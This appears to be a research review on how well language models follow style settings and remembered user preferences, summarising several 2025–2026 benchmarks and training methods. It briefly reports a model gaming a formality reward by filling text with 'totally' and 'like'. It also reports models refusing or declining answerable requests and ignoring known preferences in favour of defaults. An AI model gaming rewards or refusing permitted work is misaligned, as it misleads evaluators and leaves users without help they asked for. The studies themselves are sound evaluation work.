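When asked to make an article about a dismissed talent-show judge much more informal, the original model copied it. The trained model wrote that she was "totally getting roasted on Twitter right now" and "all like super angry". The article's formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, as requested. But its average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which adds 3.9 grades under the Flesch–Kincaid formula. Shorter words offset 1.2 of those grades, so the text ended up 2.7 grades harder to read.

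Another request was to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. The original model called a school friend "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". Its long words raised the reading level, although the user had asked for a lower one. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5 and made the post both more formal and easier to read.

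Both examples come from texts that Chang and colleagues selected to illustrate behaviours, so they don't show how often the trained model wrote this way. The first also shows a risk of training on formulas. The formality score falls when a text contains more adverbs and interjections, so the model can earn a reward by filling sentences with "totally" and "like". The researchers used the same formulas to reward the model and to evaluate it, and a judge checked only that the rewrite still described the same events. A person who wanted a relaxed version of the article might well prefer a rewrite with a higher steering error.

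The reward also had to cover both parts of the error. When the researchers rewarded the model only for moving the right distance, side effects (orthogonality) rose from 0.147 to 0.366. Rewarding it only for avoiding side effects almost eliminated them, but the model then moved texts even further from the requested level. A developer who trains a model to obey a tone setting would also have to measure length and completeness, or the model could learn to change those freely.

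### More specific requests

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that struggles with "more formal" struggles more with a precise instruction. Their benchmark, SteerEval, expresses the same wish at three levels of detail. For example, the model might be told to repeat itself more at the most general level, to restate each point immediately in different words at the next, and to include the characters "(i.e.," at the most specific. Other wishes concerned sentiment, such as enthusiasm, and personality, such as independence.

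The researchers compared written requests with activation steering on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini graded each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the goal, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. They combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any grade is low. The table shows their results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three kinds of wish.

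| Method | General goal | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written request | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Steering vector from averaged activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Activation steering gave less control as the goal became more specific. A steering vector could make the model generally more enthusiastic but could hardly ever make it write "hooray". Written requests worked about equally well at all three levels of specificity. The other two models showed broadly similar patterns, although Llama 3.1 8B was noticeably worse at including exact phrases until the prompt contained three examples.

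This is the most favourable result for prompting in these experiments. It means that a user who turns a vague wish into a concrete rule keeps control of the output, and that a written rule is more dependable than a slider when the wording matters. But the test was forgiving in other ways. Each prompt asked for only one thing, and a more enthusiastic answer could also become longer or less formal without affecting its grade, as long as it stayed fluent and on topic. SteerEval is therefore a much better test of whether a request changes the output as asked than of whether it changes anything else.

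### Everyday words for style

Most users write "be concise" or "be friendly" rather than asking for a reading grade or a fixed phrase. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 papers about conversational systems and picked out 12 such words that researchers often put in prompts. They gave GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B one word at a time. Another copy of Qwen3 8B then compared each reply with one written without a style instruction, judging which was more concise, which was more expert, and so on for all 12 qualities.

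The words mostly had their intended effects, but they also had side effects. On average over the three models, a reply written under the instruction to be concise was judged the more expert of the two only 25.6 per cent of the time, and the more helpful only 23.2 per cent. An instruction to be efficient also shortened replies but reduced judged expertise and helpfulness less, so two words that a user might treat as synonyms can have different side effects.

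The obvious remedy is to ask for both qualities. Cho and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B.

| Instruction | More concise than the plain reply | More expert than the plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 81% | 28% |
| Be expert | 48% | 71% |
| Be concise and expert | 48% | 71% |

Asking for both expertise and brevity had almost exactly the same effect as asking for expertise alone. Activation steering did no better. Adding a vector for expertise to a model told to be concise reduced the first figure to 37 per cent.

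But the remedy worked for some other combinations. Qwen3 8B became less efficient when told to be polite, but scored well on both qualities when told to be polite and efficient. Llama 3 8B could be curious and empathetic at once. Of the five combinations the researchers examined closely, only two lost much of the quality the user had asked for first, and both involved Llama 3 8B and short replies. A longer prompt can evidently fix some side effects, though users would first have to notice them.

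Some side effects of this kind may not be errors. A short answer has less room for the qualifications and technical detail that make a writer seem expert, and a small judging model may treat detail as expertise. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing attributes that a writer can change separately. A request in ordinary words can ask for qualities that conflict, and the user may want a compromise that she hasn't described. The failures with terseness in MemPABench are easier to classify as errors, because the model had a definition that specified what to leave out.

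*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes a related trade-off.

Its analysis found that telling a model to answer as an expert made replies deeper and longer but also less clear and less direct. A single overall score largely hid this because the gain in depth offset the loss in clarity, so someone choosing a prompt by its average rating might miss the change.

### Formulas, newer models and retries

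The case against relying on prompts depends heavily on Chang and colleagues' four formulas for length, reading difficulty, formality and variety of vocabulary, but few people want exactly what those formulas measure. To check the formulas, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B compare pairs of texts on each quality. Its judgments matched the formulas 84 per cent of the time on length, 73 per cent on difficulty and formality, and 67 per cent on variety, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Some of the measured steering error may therefore come from reasonable disagreement over what "more diverse language" means.

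This objection is weaker against the finding about opposed requests. A disagreement about the meaning of "formal" would affect all requests for formality, but the models did worse when formality and difficulty had to move in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues also found real users' requests about all four attributes in public collections of chatbot conversations, although those about vocabulary were mostly complaints that a text was repetitive.

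The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was among the newest that Chang and colleagues tested, and Vafa and colleagues' language models date from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, also had severe side effects, but they refused or cut short so many requests that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The small change in orthogonality between older and newer models suggests that general progress alone doesn't remove side effects, but it can't show how large they are in a model released a year later.

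Newer systems can also check and revise their output, as a person would when asked to write 300 words at an eighth-grade level. The models in Chang and colleagues' test had one attempt and no way to measure it. The prompts in *GenCtrl* (2026) tell the model that its answer was too formal, give the requested and measured levels, and ask it to try again. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies measured targets for length and readability to more recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and accepts texts between 90 and 120 per cent of the requested length.

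Feedback of this kind is an alternative to both training and blind repetition. It doesn't change the model's weights, and each attempt can use the errors found in the last one, so it might need far fewer than 128 attempts. It would take extra time and computation on every request, whereas training takes most of its time and computation once. It also requires a way to measure each attempt. A program can count words and syllables, but a person or another model would have to judge whether each draft of a letter sounds warmer without sounding less sincere, and the result could be only as reliable as that judgement.

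## Whether preferences hold over long conversations and stored memory

Few people repeat their preferences before every request. A user who wants short replies may have said so an hour ago, or may only have complained about a long one two months ago, and still expects the assistant to act on it. The preference can get lost in two ways. If the conversation is still going, the preference is in the model's context, but thousands of words may separate it from the latest question. If the conversation has ended, memory software has to save the preference and put it back into the context when it is relevant.

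Three benchmarks published between February 2025 and October 2026 test models with longer histories and less explicit preferences. They also help show how often models still fail when the preference is in their context. The prompting and training views differ over these failures.

### A stated preference, many turns later

For PrefEval, the earliest of the three, Zhao and colleagues compiled 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics. They paired each with a question to which a generic answer would probably violate the preference, such as the jazz-hater's question about New Orleans. Each preference came in three forms, one stated outright and two that emerged during a conversation, which made 3,000 pairs. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chatbot conversations between the preference and the question. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer respected the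 preference, and a manual check of 200 judgements found errors in 5 per cent.

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, followed a stated preference about 80 per cent of the time when the question came soon afterwards. Accuracy fell below 30 per cent after five turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and below 10 per cent after ten turns for most models. Ten turns came to only about 3,000 tokens, which every model could easily read.

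Zhao and colleagues then put their one-sentence reminder before the question. The table shows how often three of the strongest models followed a preference when recommending restaurants to a traveller.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

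With the one-sentence reminder, o1-preview did as well after 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, as after ten. The reminder didn't help Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro after 300 turns, although the preference was in their contexts too. The comparison covers only one of the 20 topics, and it isn't quite even, because o1-preview uses extra computation to reason before it answers.

Zhao and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own answers, and also tried showing them worked examples, but neither helped as much as the plain reminder. Retrieving the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question worked best for most models. In an easier, multiple-choice version of the test with four options, two models with retrieval still chose the suitable answer 74 and 78 per cent of the time after about 103,000 tokens.

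Prompting also changed the kinds of mistakes models made. Without a reminder, they mostly gave generic recommendations that ignored the user's preferences. With a reminder, they sometimes named the preference correctly and then recommended something that violated it. They also invented preferences the user had never expressed, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer because it supposedly lacked information about the user.

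Users who mention many likes and dislikes may get better results than these single-preference conversations suggest. When users stated other preferences during the conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first one more often, even if the others concerned different topics. Adding an earlier preference that contradicted the one being tested also helped. Zhao and colleagues suspect that several preferences together draw the model's attention to all of them.

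### Training a model to need no reminder

Zhao and colleagues also used the reminder to produce training data. They had Mistral 7B answer questions with the reminder and with no unrelated conversation in between. They then fine-tuned the same model to give those answers without the reminder, after up to ten unrelated turns. They trained the model on 80 per cent of the topics and tested it on the rest.

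Without a reminder, the fine-tuned model followed preferences more often than the original model did with retrieval. The version trained with ten intervening turns also performed much better at 70 turns than versions trained with fewer. The researchers found that training increased the model's attention to the preference by up to 4.97 per cent. Attention refers to the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one.

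This result supports both sides. Mistral learned from its own answers, so it could already write them when prompted, and training only removed the need for the prompt. But that matters to users, who won't add a reminder to every question. A developer could add one for them, using a few dozen extra tokens per request, but the table shows that in some models a reminder stops working as the conversation grows. The training data also contained only questions for which the preference mattered, so the model got no practice at ignoring a preference when it is irrelevant.

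### Preferences that users only hint at

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested newer models on a benchmark called RealPref. They used GPT-4.1 to invent 100 people, each with a life history and ten preferences, and to write their conversations with an assistant. The benchmark presents every preference in four ways:

- The user states it directly in a single message.
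- The user mentions it explicitly while discussing something else.
- The user implies it through tone or comparison, for example by wondering how anyone can bear a treadmill.
- The user reveals it over several sessions, for example by planning to try a gym, later admitting to having given up, and finally reporting that a dance class went well.

Guo and colleagues embedded these conversations in histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. On a sample of 100 answers, its scores correlated at 0.88 with human judges' scores.

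GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored highest when the user stated a preference directly, lower when the user mentioned it in passing, and lower still when the user only implied it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also did significantly better with direct statements than with any other form. Two older or weaker open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, showed no such pattern, but this is probably not a strength. Guo and colleagues suggest that models of this kind rarely looked for preferences, so the wording made little difference.

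Longer histories lowered scores in much the same way. Both GPT-5 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse at every step from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. The researchers also compared two histories of 142,000 tokens. In one, the unrelated conversations were spread throughout, while in the other most of them came after the user had revealed the preferences. The GPT-5 models did worse with the second arrangement, so the distance between the preference and the question matters as well as the total length.

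Vague hints explain little of this decline. Given only the sessions that revealed a preference, human testers picked the right answer from four at least 96 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models in the study, did equally well. It also judged correctly in 95 per cent of cases whether a single suggestion would suit a user whose preference had emerged over several sessions. On a sample of the same kind of question, but with a history of 37,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini was right 81.5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These models could presumably interpret the hints too, but they first had to find them in the longer history.

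The benchmark also casts doubt on multiple-choice tests of memory. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the questions and options but no conversation, it got 56.3 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, if a user dislikes gyms, three options involve gym-like routines, so the fourth stands out. High scores on such tests, possibly including the easier version of PrefEval, can therefore overstate how much a model remembers.

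### Reminders, retrieval and new situations

The reminder still worked on newer models. At 142,000 tokens, it improved the GPT-5 models' answers about as much as worked examples or retrieval did, while adding only about 35 tokens to the prompt. Retrieval did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B at that length, and for the GPT-5 models at 247,000 tokens. The pattern resembles the one in PrefEval: a reminder is enough as long as the model can find the preference by itself, and beyond that point software has to find it. The better 2025 models could find preferences further back than most 2024 models, so developers need to do less engineering.

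Better memory software also helped. In a small additional test, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B either retrieved passages or notes from Mem0, a program that extracts and summarises information from past conversations. The average awareness score for directly stated preferences was about 4.5 with either method, but for preferences that emerged over several sessions it was 3.7 with retrieval and 4.3 with Mem0. A summary can combine the abandoned gym and the enjoyable dance class in one note, whereas a search may return only one of them. The model's weights stayed the same, so this gain supports the view that context is enough.

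All the models did worse when they had to apply a preference to a new situation. Each invented user had three further preferences that never came up in conversation but that a reader could infer from the original ones. For instance, someone who wants bullet points in work emails would probably want a meeting summarized as an outline. A reminder helped, but even with one, the GPT-5 models scored lower on these further preferences than they had on the original ones without a reminder.

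Some of these low scores may reflect reasonable caution. One example inference that Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 to follow is that a person who buys cruelty-free cosmetics, cooks at home and likes hiking must prefer natural cleaning products. Many such people would, but an assistant that assumed so would sometimes be wrong. The awareness scale also rewards answers that mention the preference openly, so an assistant that recommends a dance class without saying that it remembers the user's trouble with gyms can lose marks even though its suggestion is right.

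### Learning from four months of complaints

MemPABench covers preferences about how an assistant should behave, which users are even less likely to spell out than the preferences about recommendations that PrefEval and RealPref mostly cover. Li and colleagues based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, then changed the names and places so that models couldn't guess preferences from knowing the shows. Each user has 28 preferences, one for work and one for private life on each of 14 aspects of the assistant's behaviour.

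Each user goes through 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the user, who never names a preference and only reacts to what the assistant has done. In one session, the assistant sends a text message without asking, and the user insists on seeing anything that goes to other people before it is sent. In five sessions, something the assistant does has a bad result, such as a flight left unbooked, and the user's preference changes. Because the users react to the assistant's behaviour, each combination of model and memory system builds up a different history.

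After the last session, the researchers gave the assistant a new task for each preference that required choosing between two or three settings. They tested four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the average over all four.

| What the assistant had to go on | Correct setting chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 45.2% |
| No memory, only the model's defaults | 49.6% |
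| Retrieval of past messages | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS, another memory program | 50.0% |
| A memory file | 59.2% |
| The preference itself, with its definition | 99.0% |

Three memory systems that search the past for passages resembling the user's latest message were no better than having no memory. For the memory file, another model regularly condenses old conversations into text, and the assistant reads the whole file each time. The file's advantage of 9.6 points is probably real (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 15.6), but the assistant is still wrong about two times in five when using it.

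To find out why searching failed, Li and colleagues examined a sample of what the assistant had read before making its choice. The text contained a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases with the three search-based systems, and in 60 of 111 with the memory file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All four systems had saved the objection, but one search-based system returned the old reminder without it, and the other two returned unrelated events. The assistant then chose to send more unprompted messages.

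Similarity helps retrieve relevant content preferences but apparently works poorly here. A question about what to cook resembles an earlier remark about being vegetarian, but a request to reschedule a meeting doesn't resemble a complaint about unwanted reminders. This would explain why retrieval worked well in PrefEval and RealPref. Li and colleagues also point to the PERMA benchmark, in which agents with Mem0, MemOS or retrieval answered most questions about content preferences correctly.

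Developers could fix this without training the model. For example, the software could keep a short list of rules about the assistant's conduct and include it with every request, much as custom instructions work now. The difference between 50 and 99 per cent in the table is the most such a change could gain, and the best evidence for the prompting view from the three benchmarks.

A rough calculation suggests that getting the information into the context isn't quite enough, though. The memory file contained a relevant preference 54 per cent of the time. Suppose that the assistant chose correctly in 99 per cent of those cases, as it did when the researchers told it the preference, and in 49.6 per cent of the others. It would then have been right overall in

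0.54 × 99.0 + 0.46 × 49.6 ≈ 76 per cent

of cases, whereas the actual figure was 59.2. A note in a long file was evidently much less useful than a plain definition. The note might be vague, out of date or filed under the wrong heading, and the assistant did sometimes apply a rule from private life to work. Better notes might close this gap, but a model that was better at using imperfect notes would also help.

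The memory file did help the assistant keep up with changed preferences. Li and colleagues counted a change as tracked only if the assistant chose correctly both before and after it. The assistant tracked 25.4 per cent of changes with the file, 11.2 per cent with no memory and 98.3 per cent when the researchers told it the current preference. Generally stronger models did not always do better. With the file, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 58.0 per cent of the time on average, while Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than most commercial assistants use, reached 62.5 per cent.

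### Knowing the preference and still not following it

When Li and colleagues told the assistant the preference, memory could not cause a failure, so any remaining failure came from the model or the wording of the prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated from 1 to 5 how well the reply and the actions matched the preference, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success. The success rates given earlier, 60 per cent for five settings and 95 per cent for the other 25, use this measure.

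Three of the five settings limit what the assistant says: terse replies, hidden reasoning, and few alternative solutions. Here the models kept adding reasons or described options they hadn't chosen. The other two settings concern how the assistant should ask for missing information. The models mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.

The researchers compared these results with the same five settings when the assistant had no memory.

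| Five hardest settings | No memory | Told the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right setting | 33% | 96% |
| Reply and actions followed the user's preference | 24% | 59% |

Telling the assistant the preference raised its score for choices by 63 points, but its score for behaviour by only 35. Without memory, 76 in every 100 responses failed, and perfect information would have corrected 35 of them. Even an ideal memory system would therefore prevent slightly fewer than half of the failures in these five settings, though it would prevent nearly all of them in most others.

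The mistakes also suggest that habit is the cause. An assistant chose the wrong setting after being told the right one only eight times, and each time it chose the setting it used by default when it had no memory.

The contrast between 60 and 95 per cent warrants some caution. Li and colleagues picked the five settings because they had the lowest success rates, and the worst five of 30 will always look worse than the rest. But the researchers ran about 45 tests per setting on average, and a difference of 35 points is too large for chance to explain much of it. The simulated users are a more serious weakness, because there are only four and the researchers chose the settings themselves wherever the television scripts gave no evidence. One Gemini model both played the users and rated the assistant. Claude Sonnet 5 rated a sample of 418 tests as a check, but a real person who asked for terse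 replies might be more or less forgiving than either model.

Someone who thinks prompts are enough could also object that the researchers tried only one wording of each preference and its definition. Examples of acceptable replies might have helped, as might an instruction to check each draft against the definition. A simple program could enforce terseness by cutting everything after the second sentence, although it might cut something the user needed. Enforcing a preference for questions is harder, because a filter may not be able to tell that the assistant has guessed a date instead of asking for it.

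For those who favour training, the five settings are an obvious place to start, because the model already chooses the right one and training could reward it for acting on that choice. MemPABench includes no training, so it doesn't test whether this would work. The fine-tuning on PrefEval and Chang and colleagues' reinforcement learning on steering error are encouraging, but neither involved an assistant that has to ask questions and carry out tasks. The three benchmarks also don't require separate weights for each user, because everyone who asks for hidden reasoning wants the same section left out.

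### The newest models

As of early October 2026, there seem to be no published results on how well GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 follow preferences over long histories. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) provides the nearest figures. It tests models as planners for mobile phone assistants and scores memory use separately. Claude Fable 5 scored 76.3 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 74.7 and Claude Opus 5 71.8, against an average of 66.1 across all models tested. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, scored only 56.4, so memory use appears to be improving quickly from one release to the next. But an assistant can recall a fact it needs for a task and still give long explanations to a user who has asked it not to.

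*Memory Tax* (2026) compares memory systems on three other benchmarks and finds, like MemPABench, that elaborate memory software is often not worth using. Plain retrieval did better than many of the specialised systems. The paper also reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, another recent OpenAI model, usually did better than a model with 27 billion parameters on two of the benchmarks but usually did worse on the third, Jiang and colleagues' PersonaMem-v2.

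The paper's explanation is that PersonaMem-v2 often pairs a personalised answer with an almost identical generic one, and Luna tends to choose the generic one. This seems connected to Luna's general reluctance to rely on stereotypes, health information or private details. If so, better memory software wouldn't raise its score, because the model can have the user's preference in its context and still choose an answer that ignores it. Some users would welcome that reluctance on health matters, but it could also affect someone who only wants the assistant to remember which restaurants she likes.

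## Whether standard post-training makes models harder to steer

When the assistants tested in MemPABench knew the right setting but chose the wrong one, they always chose their default. If post-training makes such defaults hard to override, the developer's training is making users' prompts less effective. Researchers can test this on open models released in both base and post-trained versions by giving both versions the same information about a person and comparing how well they adapt.

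*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemma-3-12B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. Post-training often made the models worse at adapting to examples, though how much worse depends heavily on the measure used.

### Drawing out a skill and overriding a prior

One use of examples in a prompt is to bring out an ability the model already has, which Sorensen and colleagues call capability elicitation. For instance, a base model shown three English sentences with their French translations mainly uses them to identify the task as translation. Post-trained models seldom need such examples because they can follow an instruction to translate.

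Other examples contain information that the model couldn't have had before. To write an email in a particular user's style, it has to learn that style from her emails and depart from the one it would otherwise use. In-context steerability is this ability to override prior tendencies using new information in the context. In Bayesian terms, the model should start with a broad prior over the ways people write, then update it as much as her emails warrant.

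A model with a strong prior needs more evidence to adapt to a user who doesn't fit it. Suppose one model assigns a 70 per cent probability to a user opening her emails with a greeting, and another assigns 99 per cent. Both are given three of her emails, none of which has a greeting, and each email is four times as likely to come from someone who skips greetings as from someone who uses them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she skips them rise by a factor of 4³, or 64. For the first model they become 64 × 30/70, about 27 to 1. For the second they become 64 × 1/99, about 0.65 to 1, so it would need a fourth such email before it predicted no greeting.

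### Base and post-trained models compared

Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, to measure this ability. Most of the tasks have no single right answer. They cover people's survey answers, film ratings and judgements about hateful comments, as well as haikus and draws from random distributions. In many tasks, all the examples come from one person, and the model has to predict that person's next answer from the earlier ones.

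The researchers gave each model a description of the task and as many examples as would fit in 1,024 tokens. They tried three prompt formats with the post-trained models and counted only the best result, so an unsuitable format probably doesn't explain the findings. They also ran eight ordinary capability tests, such as exam questions, in the same way.

| Measure | Comparisons | Post-trained model worse | No significant difference | Post-trained model better |
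|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steering tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Accuracy on capability tests | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Fit to free-text answers in steering tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |

The published counts in the first two rows add up to one less than the total, but they still clearly show that post-training mostly preserved or improved the models' ability to use examples on capability tests, while often reducing their ability to adapt to a particular person or source. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create very strong priors or focus too much on tasks with one right answer, but they didn't test these explanations.

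### How much of the damage is overconfidence

Accuracy is how often the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability matches the person's answer. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the person's answer, so a confident mistake increases the loss much more than a hesitant one. The two measures give quite different results on the World Values Survey, an international survey for which the models had to predict individuals' answers.

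| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Loss, base | Loss, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

After post-training, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but the probability it typically gave to the person's real answer fell from 22 per cent to less than 2 per cent. It was severely overconfident when it was wrong. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.015 to 0.223. Llama's rose only from 0.012 to 0.024, so post-training doesn't always cause severe overconfidence.

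Much of the damage may therefore be overconfidence, which a developer can reduce without retraining by flattening the model's probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues didn't report losses after such a correction, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain. Flattening leaves the model's most likely answer unchanged, so it couldn't reverse the 35 declines in accuracy, which look like real failures to adapt. But those declines come from the whole collection, and on the five multiple-choice tasks reserved for final tests, the post-trained models were only about 1 per cent less accurate than the base models on average.

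Overconfidence still matters when an assistant has to decide whether to act or ask first. If it is 99 per cent sure that a user would approve a message, it has little reason to check with her. Sorensen and colleagues similarly argue that agents can act safely on their own only if they know when they are unsure of a person's wishes.

Post-training also helped with some kinds of prediction. Two of the seven improvements in accuracy were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants for. On one such task, Gemma's accuracy rose from 38.0 to 44.6 per cent, but Qwen's fell from 52.0 to 46.3.

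### Following examples and following requests

Spectrum Suite mainly tests whether a model can learn from examples. A user who types "no bullet points" relies instead on the model's ability to follow explicit instructions, which post-training greatly improves. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, Gemma's score rose from 43.6 per cent for the base model to 80.6 after post-training. Llama's rose from 29.6 to 79.3 and Qwen's from 72.6 to 87.1. Replacing an assistant with its base model would therefore leave most users with stated preferences worse off, even if the base model learned more from samples of their writing.

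This difference in basic competence also makes the two versions harder to compare. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares them as judges of writing and finds that base models of up to 12 billion parameters can't judge from a written rubric. The 12-billion-parameter base models even failed a test of whether they scored real texts above scrambled words. Any gap between the versions therefore reflects both their skill as judges and their knowledge of people's preferences. In Spectrum Suite, this problem probably makes the damage from post-training look smaller than it is, because the base models often did better despite being worse at following instructions.

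Results from personalised question answering are more favourable to post-training. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, instruction-tuned versions of three models scored about 2 per cent higher on average than the base versions after training on the task, so any harm from standard post-training did not leave them at a disadvantage. They also started with higher rewards and learned faster.

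Two papers compare the versions without using prompts to steer them. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steers models through their internal representations. It uses Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. On the paper's scale, the base model scored 0. The ordinary assistant's score fell from 1.8 after fine-tuning on example answers to 0.3 at the end of training, while the reasoning model's rose from 4.2 to 6.4. These scores are all low, but they suggest that the type of post-training matters more than whether a model has had any.

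*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) instead removes selected weights to bring out a persona. Its best method scored 70.5 per cent on a test of wealth-seeking with the instruction-tuned Llama 2 13B and 66.0 per cent with the base model. These results are weak evidence of what ordinary users could achieve with prompts.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Sorensen and colleagues also used the training part of Spectrum Suite to make models better at adapting. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model and repeats these steps:

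1. Choose a task, such as one person's survey answers, and begin the training text with a description of it. Leave the description out one time in five.
2. Shuffle the examples. Each has an output y and may have an input x, such as the survey question.
3. Place the examples one after another, so that the model predicts each output after reading the previous ones.
4. Calculate the loss on the outputs only, and skip the first output if there is no description.
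5. Update the weights and move on to the next task, going through the collection once.

For a description z, the loss on a sequence of n examples is

−Σ_j log p(y_j | z, x_1, y_1, …, x_{j−1}, y_{j−1}, x_j), with j running from 1 to n

The model predicts the first output from only the description and perhaps an input, so it does best by spreading its probability over every plausible answer. Each further example gives it more information about the person or source, and it reduces the loss by updating its prediction to the right degree. Shuffling the examples trains it to ignore their order. Training on the data only once discourages it from memorising individual answers instead of learning how answers vary.

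Spectrum Tuning computes the loss only on outputs, as ordinary fine-tuning on example answers does, but it gives the model many answers from the same source, where ordinary fine-tuning usually gives one good answer to each request. Training used about 38,800 sequences and took 16 to 30 hours per model on four A100 GPUs.

The next tests used tasks from sources not used in training. Spectrum Tuning achieved a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in ten, better in three and worse in two. On free-text tasks, the fit was about the same in 28 comparisons, better in four and worse in one. The method therefore usually preserved the base model's steerability and sometimes improved it.

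An additional experiment applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been through ordinary post-training, which gives more direct evidence on whether that post-training does permanent harm. The table gives averages over the three model families, with loss and accuracy relative to the standard version of Spectrum Tuning. The last column shows how many different valid answers a model produced in 100 attempts when given only a description of what to write.

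| Model | Multiple-choice loss | Multiple-choice accuracy | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.99 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary post-training | 2.62 | 0.98 | 11.7 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36.7 |
| Ordinary post-training, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.02 | 33.4 |

The last row is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a shared model to be steerable. Fairly brief extra training removed nearly all the additional loss, so ordinary post-training evidently hadn't destroyed the models' ability to adapt. But Sorensen and colleagues didn't report whether the models remained good assistants after the extra training.

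After Spectrum Tuning from its base version, Gemma scored only 40.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The researchers noticed that their models often ignored requirements such as "In five words", and they acknowledge that good chat performance and broad adaptability might be fundamentally in tension. A developer would have to show that one model can both learn from a user's past emails and keep to five words when she asks.

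Castillo and colleagues think developers should address steerability before post-training, because post-training uses only about the last 1 per cent of the training text. During pretraining, they spliced together segments of text so that the preceding words were less useful for predicting what came next, which made their model rely more on its control labels. Spectrum Tuning applies a similar principle, since a model can't predict a stranger's answers well without using the context.

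### Training a model towards one side

A comparison of released models can't show which part of post-training made them harder to steer, because developers change many things at once. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated one possible cause by training models to favour one side of a disagreement about values. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Afterwards, they asked each model to answer new questions according to one outlook and then the other.

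Before this training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88 per cent of questions. That figure dropped to 27 per cent after 48 training updates and to 0.9 per cent by the end. The final models chose the favoured answer almost every time, regardless of the instruction. The same happened on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

The models did much better when they could answer in their own words. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully adopts the requested outlook, Llama's average fell only from 6.28 to 5.85. When it was asked to argue against its training, the average fell to 5.12, still on the requested side of neutral. The training had used only multiple-choice questions, which probably explains why it did the most harm in that format. A user who asked for advice would notice that the model expressed her view more weakly, but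 it wouldn't usually argue for the opposite view.

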